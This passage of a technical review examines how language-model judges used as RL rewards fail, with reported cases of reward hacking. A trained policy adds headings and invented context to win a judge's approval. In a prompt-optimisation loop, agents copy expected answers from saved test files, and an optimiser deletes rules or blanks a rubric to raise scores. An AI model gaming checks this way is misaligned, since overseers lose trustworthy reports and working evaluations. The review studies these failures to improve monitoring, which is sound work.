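To test whether the judge was rewarding this style, Su told GPT-4o to add headings, bullet points and more structure to the saved responses without changing the answers. Su then repeated the test with GPT-5. The table shows the share of responses the judge accepted.

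| Policy (Qwen3-4B) | Questions | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| 45% math mix | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| 45% math mix | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |

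Rewriting raised the normal policies' scores by 7 to 17 points, so this judge seems to favor structured responses whichever model writes them. Su concludes that the exploited policy gained little because it had already learned the style the judge scored highest. Three of the exploited policy's four results fit that explanation. The exception is SimpleQA, where the GPT-4o rewrite raised its score by 10 points, about as much as it raised the normal policies' scores.

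Style probably explains only part of the effect. The exploited policy scored 26 points higher on SimpleQA than the untrained one, and rewriting the untrained policy's responses closed only 12 to 15 points of that gap. The invented "Key context" sections may account for some of the rest, because false statements that support a wrong answer could make it more convincing.

The rewriting models may also have corrected some of the answers, since both know far more facts than a 4B model. Su doesn't report recounting the known answers after the rewriting, which would have shown whether this happened. A more direct test would have been to remove the headings and the invented context from the exploited responses, one at a time, and measure how much the judge's acceptance rate fell each time.

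### Did the math protect the mixed runs?

Neither of the two Qwen3-4B runs that mixed math with HotpotQA showed the jump, but the sweep is weak evidence that verified rewards prevented reward hacking.

The other three models also trained on HotpotQA alone with the same judge and did not exploit it. Twelve of the 16 runs included HotpotQA rewards, four on their own and eight mixed with math. If mixing made no difference and exactly one of the 12 runs was going to exploit the judge, it would be an unmixed run a third of the time. The sweep also had only one run for each combination of model and mix. Zhou's Gemma runs turned out differently with different random seeds, so repeating any of these 16 runs might also have given a different result.

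It is also unclear how the math problems would have helped. In the mixed runs, the judge's grade was still the entire reward on every HotpotQA question, and only the share of those questions changed. A math checker ignores headings and bullet points, so it gives the policy no reason to avoid them unless they make its answers worse.

A simpler possibility is that the mixed runs had too little HotpotQA for the exploit to emerge before training ended. Lyu, Zhao and Qin found that the number of steps before onset is inversely proportional to the number of responses per step that contain the exploit. If that applied here, an exploit that took 400 steps to emerge on HotpotQA alone would take about 890 steps when HotpotQA made up 45% of the data, and 1,000 at 40%. Su doesn't give the length of the runs, so they may have ended before then. To distinguish the two explanations, a team could replace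 the math with other data that have no effect on the exploit, or extend the mixed runs until they had used as many HotpotQA questions as the unmixed one.

### A shorter grading prompt

Su then replaced the judge's prompt. The original, which Mao and colleagues print in full, was the long prompt that OpenAI published with SimpleQA. It contains examples of each grade and many rules for special cases, several of which require leniency, for example about typos and omitted details. Numbers must be correct to the last significant figure of the known answer, but one of the prompt's examples accepts a height of 1.75 when the known answer is 1.73 m.

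The new prompt is only a few lines long. The judge must decide whether the predicted answer means the same as the known one, and may reply only "correct" or "incorrect". Su also lowered the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, from 0.5 to 0. Su has since trained many more policies with different models, data and prompts, and has seen no more reward hacking.

The shorter prompt may well be safer, since it leaves less room for interpretation. But the old judge was exploited in only one of the 12 runs that used it on HotpotQA, so even if the new judge were no better, ten later runs would all look normal 42% of the time. It would take 35 normal runs to bring that chance below 5%, and Su doesn't say how many later runs there were. The new judge also grades the tests, so a gradual rise in its errors could look like progress unless someone keeps comparing its scores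 with the known answers. Having the new judge grade the 40 phantom answers from the exploited run would be an easy first check.

Mao and colleagues warn that weaker judges may accept long but wrong answers, which can lead to reward hacking. They used GPT-4o to avoid this, but GPT-4o was the judge that failed in Su's sweep.

### Loops that rewrite prompts

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps whichever version scores best. Although the loops never change the model's parameters, selecting for a high score can favor a judge's mistakes much as GRPO does. Wahi ran such loops for several months on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. The evidence is anecdotal, because most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, each figure comes from one run, and outsiders can't repeat the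 work on Wahi's internal systems.

One case closely resembles reward hacking in training. An agent (a model set up to carry out a task) had to decide whether a contract clause broke a rule and explain why. Human reviewers had labeled the clauses, and a judge compared the agent's explanations with the reviewers'. A model optimizing the agent learned to make it begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of terms that the judge favored. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding clauses that broke the rule.

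In another case, agents that could read files found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a set of contracts, whereas the same instructions without file access led to a pass rate of 68.1%. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the known answers would not have revealed the copying. Wahi noticed it because one of the 47 cases was impossible. Its expected answer mistakenly treated a period in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation, which no honest reading of the contract would produce. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. If a policy can find the known answers to an audit set, the judge and the answer key will agree on every response, and the set is useless for monitoring.

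Some labels were also wrong because a software fault recorded contracts as compliant when the reviewers had said they were not. One of these contracts lacked required tax clauses, and the agent correctly reported that. The wrong label made the agent's report look like a false alarm, so the optimizing model deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. Agreement with the labels improved because the agent had become worse at checking contracts.

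### Tuning the judge until it agrees

Wahi also used a loop to improve the judge, which rated code from 1 to 5. The loop rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. It measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the two sets of ratings.

In an early version, the optimizing model replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote free text without ratings, and the software that read its output silently filled in a 3 each time. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s. The loop therefore selected the broken instructions as the best version.

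This measure is a poor guide to the quality of a judge that supplies rewards. Suppose reviewers rate three responses to the same question 2, 3 and 4. A judge that rates them 3, 4 and 5 has an error of 1, while a judge that always gives a 3 has an error of 0.67. Yet under GRPO, the first judge would train a policy exactly as the reviewers' ratings would, and the second would provide no signal.

Later, Wahi tuned the judge's instructions on 15 code directories until 80% of its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings. With the same instructions, the judge matched only 51.9% of the reference ratings on the full set of 54 directories. If the 15 are among the 54, the judge matched 12 of those 15 and 16 (41%) of the other 39.

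Some of that drop may not come from overfitting. Engineers rated only the 15 directories, and a language model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39, so the reference ratings may be less reliable for those 39. Fifteen cases are also so few that, even without any tuning, 12 matches would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Wahi also gives the tuning set size as 10 in one place, which would make the rate on the rest 45%.

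Overfitting still probably explains much of the gap, because the loop kept whichever instructions did best on those few cases. A team can overfit its judge in the same way by editing the prompt until the judge agrees with the answer key on the audit set. The measured disagreement will then be low at the start of training, but the judge may be no better on other questions. The team therefore needs separate known-answer questions for tuning the judge and for monitoring it.

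## When the judge rejects correct answers

Most of the mistakes described so far were judges accepting wrong answers. Judges also reject correct answers, and a policy that may reply "I don't know" can respond by no longer answering. Gupta and Joshi conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives when Youden's J is the same, but most of the studies in their survey trained policies on math, where the policy has to give some answer.

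Judges also tend to reject particular kinds of correct answer. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked three judges' verdicts on math answers by hand. GPT-4o had a false-negative rate of 10% and accepted no wrong answers, while Gemma-2-27b had a false-positive rate of 15% and rejected no right ones. Every error involved units. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers rejected 15% of those that human raters called correct and accepted 3% of the incorrect ones. It marked down some answers that were accurate but not specific enough. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. The right answers they rejected were mostly in competition math, where unusual notation misled them, and in questions whose answer depended on context.

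### Training a policy to answer or abstain

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, tests how such clusters affect a policy. It covers 814 GRPO runs with two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each run, the policy trained on 750 short factual questions for 120 steps and then answered about 750 new ones. It earned a reward of 1 if the grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the chance of acceptance is above one half.

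One grader matched strings against an answer key. Five others were judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters that were given the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Yue and Vance also used a much stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5), a judge that was given the reference answer, and graders whose errors they placed by hand.

At a cut-off of 0.5, the small judges accepted 62–87% of the untrained policies' answers on PopQA, one of the three question sets, including 18–55% of the wrong ones. Most of the policies trained with these judges learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's cut-off until it accepted 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers. They also used a "key-matched" cut-off, at which the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does.

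A strict cut has an unavoidable cost. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A of all answers, then

false-negative rate ≥ 1 − A/ρ

About 83% of Llama's PopQA answers were correct, so a judge that accepts only 35% of all the answers must reject at least 58% of the correct ones. Judges differ in which correct answers they reject.

### Twelve answers about former states

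Seventeen of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists, and Llama answered twelve of them correctly before training. At the 35% cut, the Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected eleven of the twelve. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the right capital for the Roman Republic, which was below the 0.98 cut-off.

Yue and Vance then asked about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former-state capitals. After training with this judge, it replied "I don't know" to 98% of those 187, but to only 1% of the present-day capitals it had known. With the other three judges tested at this cut, it refused to give 89–94% of the former-state capitals. The Qwen policy refused to give 53–82%.

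Strictness alone explains part of this. Yue and Vance trained policies on the answer key and added enough random rejections to make them abstain equally often. Llama then refused 50% of the former-state capitals, and Qwen refused 19%. To isolate the rest of the effect, they built graders that copied a judge's rejections, then changed only the verdicts on the twelve training answers.

| Rejections copied from | Of the twelve, rejected | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
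|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral judge, 35% cut | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Mistral judge, 35% cut | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Mistral judge, 35% cut | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Mistral judge, 35% cut | 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Qwen judge, key-matched cut | 0 | 5% | not run |
| Qwen judge, key-matched cut | 12 | 90% | not run |

The percentages are shares of the former-state capitals that the policy knew before training. The first four rows each average two runs per policy, and the last two each average three. With none of the twelve rejected at the strict cut, the two Llama runs refused 9% and 54%, so the 31% average is rough. But in every comparison, each run with all twelve rejected lost more capitals than any run with none rejected.

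### Equal totals can hide the loss

The last two rows of the table matter most for a team that logs disagreement. The two graders differed on twelve questions out of 750. Of the 646 training questions that Llama could answer correctly, one grader rejected 186 (a false-negative rate of 0.29) and the other rejected 198 (0.31). A log of the overall rate would show almost no difference between a grader that leaves the former-state capitals alone and one that removes 90% of them. The policies' abstention rates on ordinary new questions were also similar, at 8% with the first grader and 6% with the second.

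Real judges caused the same loss at this cut, though less consistently. Llama refused 42% of the former-state capitals after training with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, against 7% with OLMo and 3% with Gemma. With equally strict random rejections, it refused 4–5%. Single runs with the two harmful judges ranged from 10% to 68%, so one run could make a judge look harmless or very harmful. For the Qwen policy, two runs per judge were too few to separate the judges' effect from the policy's own uncertainty, so the evidence at this cut comes from Llama.

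A team would have good reasons to choose the key-matched cut. At this cut, with the Qwen and Mistral judges, Llama scored 81–82 out of 100 on the true reward, which is the training reward recalculated with verified answers. It scored 82 at the default cut-off, but with about three times as many wrong answers. The key-matched cut is also set so that the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key, which makes the acceptance gap between them about zero before training. For Llama's untrained answers, the stricter cut lowers the Qwen judge's false-positive rate from 0.49 to 0.18, but it also raises the false-negative rate from 0.13 to 0.26, which a team watching only the false-positive rate would miss.

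At the 35% cut, policies trained with the judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, about as many as the 26.6 withheld by policies trained with random rejections at the same level of abstention. The judges changed which kinds of question the policies refused without increasing the total number of lost answers.

### How a rejection becomes a refusal

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times, giving the right capital seven times and "I don't know" once. Under the answer key, each right answer gets a reward of 1 and the abstention gets 0.5, so their GRPO advantages are +0.38 and −2.65. If the judge rejects the capital, each right answer gets 0 and the abstention still gets 0.5, so the advantages change sign to −0.38 and +2.65.

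In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained policies with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is Yue and Vance's reward doubled and shifted down by one, so GRPO treats the two identically. In groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, the share of abstentions rose throughout training. A judge that rejects a known capital makes a group of right answers score like one of these groups.

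Before training, Llama answered some of the questions about capitals correctly in all 32 samples, so a group of eight would often contain no abstention to reinforce. Abstaining presumably starts on questions where the policy is less confident and then spreads to the others.

A judge that rejects correct answers may do little lasting damage if the policy cannot abstain. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark. The policies stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. But if a judge rejects the correct answer "Rome", the policy has no other way to write it that the judge would accept, so "I don't know" is the only reply that still earns any reward.

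Once a policy refuses a kind of question, training may be slow to make it answer again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a policy that answers with probability p. The reward's push toward answering and the pull of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its untrained version, are both proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers one time in a hundred, so both forces are weak when the policy rarely answers. In the paper's experiment with a 1.5B model, it took at most ten updates for the policy to stop answering questions that it could still solve.

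Their proof assumes that answering every question loses reward on average, as it does when a judge accepts only 35% of answers and abstaining earns a reward of 0.5. It also assumes a simpler policy than a real language model. In 31 of Yue and Vance's 814 runs, the policy ended up saying "I don't know" to at least 95% of new questions. Four of these runs used an answer key, on a question set where string matching rejected many valid answers.

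The trained policies could still give most of the capitals they had refused to name. Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" when the policies generated their answers. For the four judges at the 35% cut, Llama then gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused, and Qwen for 90%. Most of these answers were the same as before training. For the Roman Empire, Llama said "Rome" before training, "I don't know" after it, and "Rome" again with the refusal blocked. But among the policies that refused nearly everything, the four trained on the answer key were right on 4% of new questions when forced to answer, against 26% for the untrained policy.

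### What carries over to new questions

The loss of a whole category contrasts with how a policy learned wrong answers, which it mostly memorized one at a time. On its training questions, the policy's judge accepted its wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did, compared with 3 points more often on new questions. Training returned to each question about five times, and the accepted wrong answers built up with each return.

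Yue and Vance compared several kinds of grader error on one scale by dividing each kind's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| Grader error | Share of the effect that carries over |
|---|---|
| Accepting a random set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rejecting right answers on a random half of each question type | 0.04 |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
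| A strict judge's own rejections | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepting wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejecting most right answers of certain question types | 0.77–0.87 |

An error carries over when the policy can recognize the relevant feature in a new question or in its own answer. The policy can recognize length, layout and question type, but not the judge's verdict on one particular wrong name. This fits Su's accidental finding that section headings learned on HotpotQA also raised the judge's scores on SimpleQA.

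A stylistic habit learned in training can also be useful. Training with the OLMo judge made Llama answer one question set in full sentences, about twice as long as before. Llama then got about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong right, counting only those it still answered, compared with 12% after training on the answer key. Some of that gain may come from generous grading of longer answers, which Yue and Vance found when they read a sample.

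If the audit questions also appear in training, a rise in the false-positive rate may come from memorized answers that will never appear elsewhere. If they don't, a rise suggests a behavior that extends beyond the training questions, but the audit misses wrong answers the policy has memorized for those questions. The rate is worth logging separately for each kind of audit question.

Training with a grader that knew the right answers also helped little on new questions. Those policies corrected only about one more answer per hundred questions than policies whose grader did not know the answers, whether they were trained with the answer key, Sonnet or a judge that saw the reference.

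The knowledge-free grader was a vote by the untrained policy. If at least 20 of its 32 sampled answers to a question agreed, the majority answer became the answer key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. Policies trained this way scored on average 0.2 points below those trained on the real key, and refused to answer 9–11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The method failed for the Qwen policy on one question set, where it was 3.4 points worse because the policy's samples often agreed on a wrong answer.

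### Juries reject the same answers

Adding judges did not stop policies from refusing questions about the capitals of former states. Yue and Vance trained policies on the majority vote of five judges, with the cutoff set to accept 35% of answers. The vote separated right from wrong answers better than the individual judges did, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers in this category. The Qwen policy then refused 85% of the category's questions, and the Llama policy refused 95%. The judges' errors overlapped too much for voting to correct them. On PopQA, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76–88% of cases.

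*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures this kind of overlap with the same correction that applies to several responses to one question. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The best single judge was clearly more accurate than the panel on two of the three datasets and equally accurate on the third. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Neither study used the judges as rewards.

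A reference panel's agreement with the training judge's rejections is weak evidence that the rejected answers were wrong, because judges can make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find these shared mistakes, and known-answer tasks can serve as that set.

### Logging rejections by category

The judge's false-negative rate, the obvious metric to log at each checkpoint, can improve because the policy has stopped giving correct answers that the judge rejects. Suppose a policy gives 100 correct answers before training. The judge rejects nine of the ten in one category and nine of the other 90, so its false-negative rate is 0.18. If training then teaches the policy to refuse every question in that category, only the other 90 answers remain, and the rate falls to 0.10.

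Before training, a team can save the untrained policy's correct answers, have the judge score them, and count the rejections by type of question. During training, the team can check which of those questions the policy has stopped answering, grouped the same way. It can then block refusals on those questions to see whether the policy can still answer them correctly.

Choosing the categories is the hard part. Of ten kinds of PopQA question, the judges rejected the smallest share of Llama's confident correct answers on "capital", at 18%, because most of those questions were about familiar countries. Yet on 2,569 new PopQA questions, the gap in refusals between policies trained with the judges and policies trained with random rejections was largest on capitals. The problem was visible in the judges' rejection rates only when questions about former states were counted separately.

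Counting rejections by question type did work for "In what country is X?". In training, the judges had rejected 62% of Llama's confident correct answers to these questions. On new questions of this type, policies trained with judges at the 35% cut refused to give 83% of the answers Llama was sure of, compared with 42% for policies trained with random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key. At the key-matched cut, policies trained with judges refused no more of these answers than those trained with random rejections.

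Categories can also contain very few examples. An audit set of 750 questions drawn like these would include about twelve right answers about former states. If a judge rejects 29% of right answers at random, it will reject eight or more of those twelve about 0.8% of the time. With 50 categories of that size, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three. A low count can also hide a real problem. Four rejections out of twelve were below average for the strict Mistral judge, which rejected more than half of all right answers, yet Llama went on to refuse 85% of the questions in that category.

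When a category looks suspicious, the team can write more questions of that kind before training starts. Fifty right answers would narrow the 95% margin on a rejection rate of 0.30 to about 13 points either way. Yue and Vance's list of 270 former states shows that this doesn't have to take much work. A first pass doesn't need labels. The answers that the untrained policy gave in at least 31 of 32 samples were right about 90% of the time, and counting how often the judge rejected them ranked the question types in almost the same order as the labeled count did.

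The count is better at finding categories at risk than at predicting how much the policy will refuse, because the policy's refusal rate isn't proportional to the judge's rejection rate. At the key-matched cut, the OLMo judge rejected 44% of Llama's right answers about former states, and its policy refused 7%. At the 35% cut, the judge rejected 46% of the right answers about present-day states, and its policy refused 5%. For former states, the judge rejected 84% and the policy refused 89%.

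## Judge errors that did little harm, and mistakes in the answer key

Most of the runs described so far went wrong, but a judge can often disagree with the answer key without spoiling training. Several studies trained policies on rewards with many errors and found little damage. In other cases, the judge was right and the checker or the answer key was wrong.

### Rewards inverted at random

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter policy on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. To imitate a faulty checker, the team randomly chose, each time a question came up, whether to swap passes and failures for all 16 responses. They ran the real tests on 90 held-out problems, where the untrained policy scored 0.487. Each row of the table averages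 the scores at steps 239 and 259 over four to six runs.

| Chance of inversion | Held-out score | Change from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At 20%, the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 0.20. The policy still lost less than one point, though the interval includes a loss of almost three.

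This follows from how GRPO computes advantages. When one response of four is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Inverting all four rewards flips the sign of each advantage without changing its size. If that happens 20% of the time, the average advantages are 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean ones, or +1.04 and −0.35. The updates are weaker on average but still favor the right response. The factor 0.6 is Youden's J, which falls to 0 when the chance of inversion is 50%.

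The score at 50% noise is too low and varied too much between runs to support much of a conclusion. Even at that level, the reward still carried some information, because the team never inverted a penalty of 0.25 for responses without a code block. Early responses often ran out of tokens before producing any code, so part of what the policies learned at every noise level may have been to finish their answers. The team can't separate this from better programming using its records.

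Errors at the same rate can do different amounts of harm. When the team inverted the results of individual responses 10% of the time, the best held-out score averaged 0.864, compared with 0.891 when it inverted whole groups and 0.900 for clean training. Inverting a whole group either preserves or reverses the order of its responses, while an error on one response can rank a wrong program above a right one in a group that is otherwise scored correctly. The 0.864 average comes from only two runs, but judges' errors probably resemble individual inversions more than whole-group ones.

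Judges also differ from this simulation because they tend to repeat their mistakes, as GPT-4o did when Su had it grade the same answers five times. Plesner and colleagues redraw their inversions at every encounter, and they note that these inversions do not represent persistent blind spots.

### A judge that predicts test results

The same team then replaced the unit tests with a model judge that read the program and predicted whether each test would pass. The team also ran the tests to measure how often the judge was right. With a 30B judge, the policy's held-out score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4B judge, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and ended at 0.652. The best score with the real tests as reward was 0.900.

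The team tracked precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct, and recall, the share of correct results that the judge accepts. Precision is 1 minus the phantom rate, and recall is 1 minus the false-negative rate. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the 4B judge had lower precision. In the 4B judge's run, the reward from the judge kept rising while the held-out score fell, much as in the exploited runs of Wang and Zhou.

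The team does not claim that the policy exploited the judge. The reward was measured on training problems and the held-out score on other problems, and there was only one run per judge. The difference in precision is also hard to interpret, because each judge scored a different policy's programs. Precision, like the phantom rate, depends on the policy's accuracy, so the 4B judge may have looked worse partly because its policy was worse. Scoring the same saved programs with both judges would have settled this.

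The 30B judge's run is a clearer example of disagreement that did not spoil training. The judge lowered the policy's score by about three points at the peak and between one and two at the end, though another run might have turned out differently.

### Rubric judges with very different error rates

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used rubrics instead of unit tests in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They selected 12 judges from 52 candidates and used them to train policies on HealthBench and on PRBench, a collection of legal and financial questions. A reference panel of three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) graded the same responses as the judges did, criterion by criterion, and later scored the trained policies.

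The team published each judge's accuracy, precision and recall against the panel. The table shows the approximate error rates those figures imply for six of the judges on the hard HealthBench questions. A false positive is a criterion that the judge marks as met and the panel does not. Before training, the 8B policy scored 0.16 and the 1.7B policy 0.08.

| Judge | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Youden's J | 8B policy after training | 1.7B policy after training |
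|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Qwen3 Next 80B wrongly credited more than twice as many unmet criteria as GPT oss 20B, yet the 8B policies trained with the two judges ended up about equally good. LFM2's verdicts carried almost no information. The 1.7B policy trained with it collapsed to responses of about one token, but the 8B policy still improved slightly. The Qwen3 8B judge had ordinary error rates, but policies of all three sizes trained with it ended below their starting scores, and the team could not find the cause.

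Error rates per criterion are only a rough guide to how much the judge's errors affect training. The reward is a weighted sum of the criteria, with some negative weights, and GRPO uses only the differences between these sums within a group of responses. Wrongly crediting a criterion in every response therefore cancels out, but wrongly crediting it only in responses with a certain style rewards or penalizes that style, even when the error rate is the same.

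This study can't show whether the judges became less reliable during training, because it measured their error rates on a fixed set of responses. It also included no dedicated test for reward hacking. On PRBench, average response length grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 4,900 under the various judges, and by the end 35–96% of responses hit the 5,000-token limit. The extra text may have been useful elaboration or padding that raised the judges' scores. The panel also consists of language models, so the same padding may have raised its scores too. The study included no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so small differences in the table may be noise.

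Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, tracked their judges during training. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of newly credited criteria that their panel rejected grew from 39% to 65% under a weak medical judge but showed no such trend under a strong one. A judge can therefore pass the kind of check used in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* and still become less reliable later.

### Coding tests that accept wrong programs

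The inverted rewards were random, and the rubric study had no answer key. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors that are consistent and easy to check. MBPP has three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. The same wrong program passes every time, so the error never averages out. An extended version of the benchmark adds about 105 tests per problem, which can be used to check for these errors.

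Zhang trained one group of 1.5B policies on the original tests and another on the extra tests alone. Both groups trained for 400 steps on the same 250 problems, with the same five random seeds. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both groups on held-out problems. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, writing down the analysis and the criterion for success before collecting the data. A difference of less than 1.5 points would count as harmless.

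The policies trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.75. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, with no visible effect on held-out performance. Zhang classified all 2,821 programs that earned reward on the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found genuine bugs in 47.57% of them. The rest failed for reasons that Zhang did not count as real errors in the program. Repeating the experiment with two other small models gave shares of 45.37% and 62.78%.

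Training did not make these false positives more common. Their rate was at its long-run level from the first steps, and it stayed flat in two model families and declined in the third. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. The largest group of wrong programs had 55 members, all different, and none looked like a deliberate trick. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests rewarded mistakes the policies already made and did not lead to new ones.

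A check that took little compute predicted, before training, where the false positives would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives rewarded later. A team could run the same check on a model judge, but the sample would miss any errors the judge makes on patterns that the untrained policy rarely produces.

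The result covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps, though there was still no growth when training continued to twice as many steps. In one of the three model families, performance on held-out problems with leaky tests improved less under the leaky reward, but the other two families did not clearly show the same pattern.

### Errors a policy can seek out

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent conflicts between such results and the exploitation studies disappear once errors are sorted by whether the policy can exploit them. They call a systematic error exploitable if it rewards wrong answers and the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. In their survey, random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable errors lead to stagnation or collapse, and systematic errors that the policy can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually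 or do bounded harm.

This fits most of the cases. Plesner and colleagues inverted rewards, but a policy could do nothing to cause this. MBPP's leaky tests accept specific wrong programs for specific problems, so learning one doesn't help with the next problem. That matches what Li, Pandey and Chen found with their tiny network. By contrast, the section headings in Su's run and the planted phrases in CHERRL worked on any question.

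The scheme also has weaknesses. Random errors sometimes do serious harm. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which a Llama policy collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although a Qwen policy still reached 72.0% on a math benchmark with 40% flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. In another study, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the training set-up. Errors the policy can't exploit can also do harm. When researchers replaced correct answers with the model's own wrong ones, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced.

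A larger problem is that researchers often can't tell in advance whether an error is exploitable. The 3B judge in Wang's experiments accepted ordinary arithmetic slips and flawed plans, with no obvious trigger, yet training more than tripled its false-positive rate. Zhou's Gemma judge had the same weaknesses in all five runs, and the policy exploited them in three. Calling an error exploitable only after a policy has exploited it explains nothing. Researchers can use Lyu, Zhao and Qin's exposure measure to make a prediction before training, but only for patterns that someone has thought to list.

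The survey's evidence is also narrow, as Gupta and Joshi acknowledge. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters.

In a training log, the two kinds of error should look different over time. Random errors keep the false-positive rate constant, at 0.20 in the example above, and Zhang's persistent errors also stayed flat, but exploitation made the rate climb. A high but steady rate is therefore weak evidence of harm. A climbing rate needs an explanation, which could be that the checker has started to make more mistakes.

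### Right answers that the checker rejects

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but they often reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that they reject 7–14% of right answers in math and 42–65% in general science. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were right. A judge that made no mistakes would have had an apparent false-positive rate of 0.385 on those responses.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured which answers checkers reject by rewriting known answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or a period at the end. Any rejection is then certainly a mistake, and no person has to judge it. Xin tested four widely used checkers on 307,420 pairs of answers made in this and similar ways. Each checker accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers it is supposed to handle. The 53.8% came from one configuration of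 a popular library, whose default configuration accepted 79.9%. The two configurations disagreed on half of the equivalent answers.

Trivial whitespace and punctuation issues caused 93.0% of the default configuration's mistakes. Another checker was correct whenever it gave a verdict, but it gave none on 12.7% of the answers because it could not read them. If a team counts missing verdicts as "wrong", all of those answers will look like judge errors.

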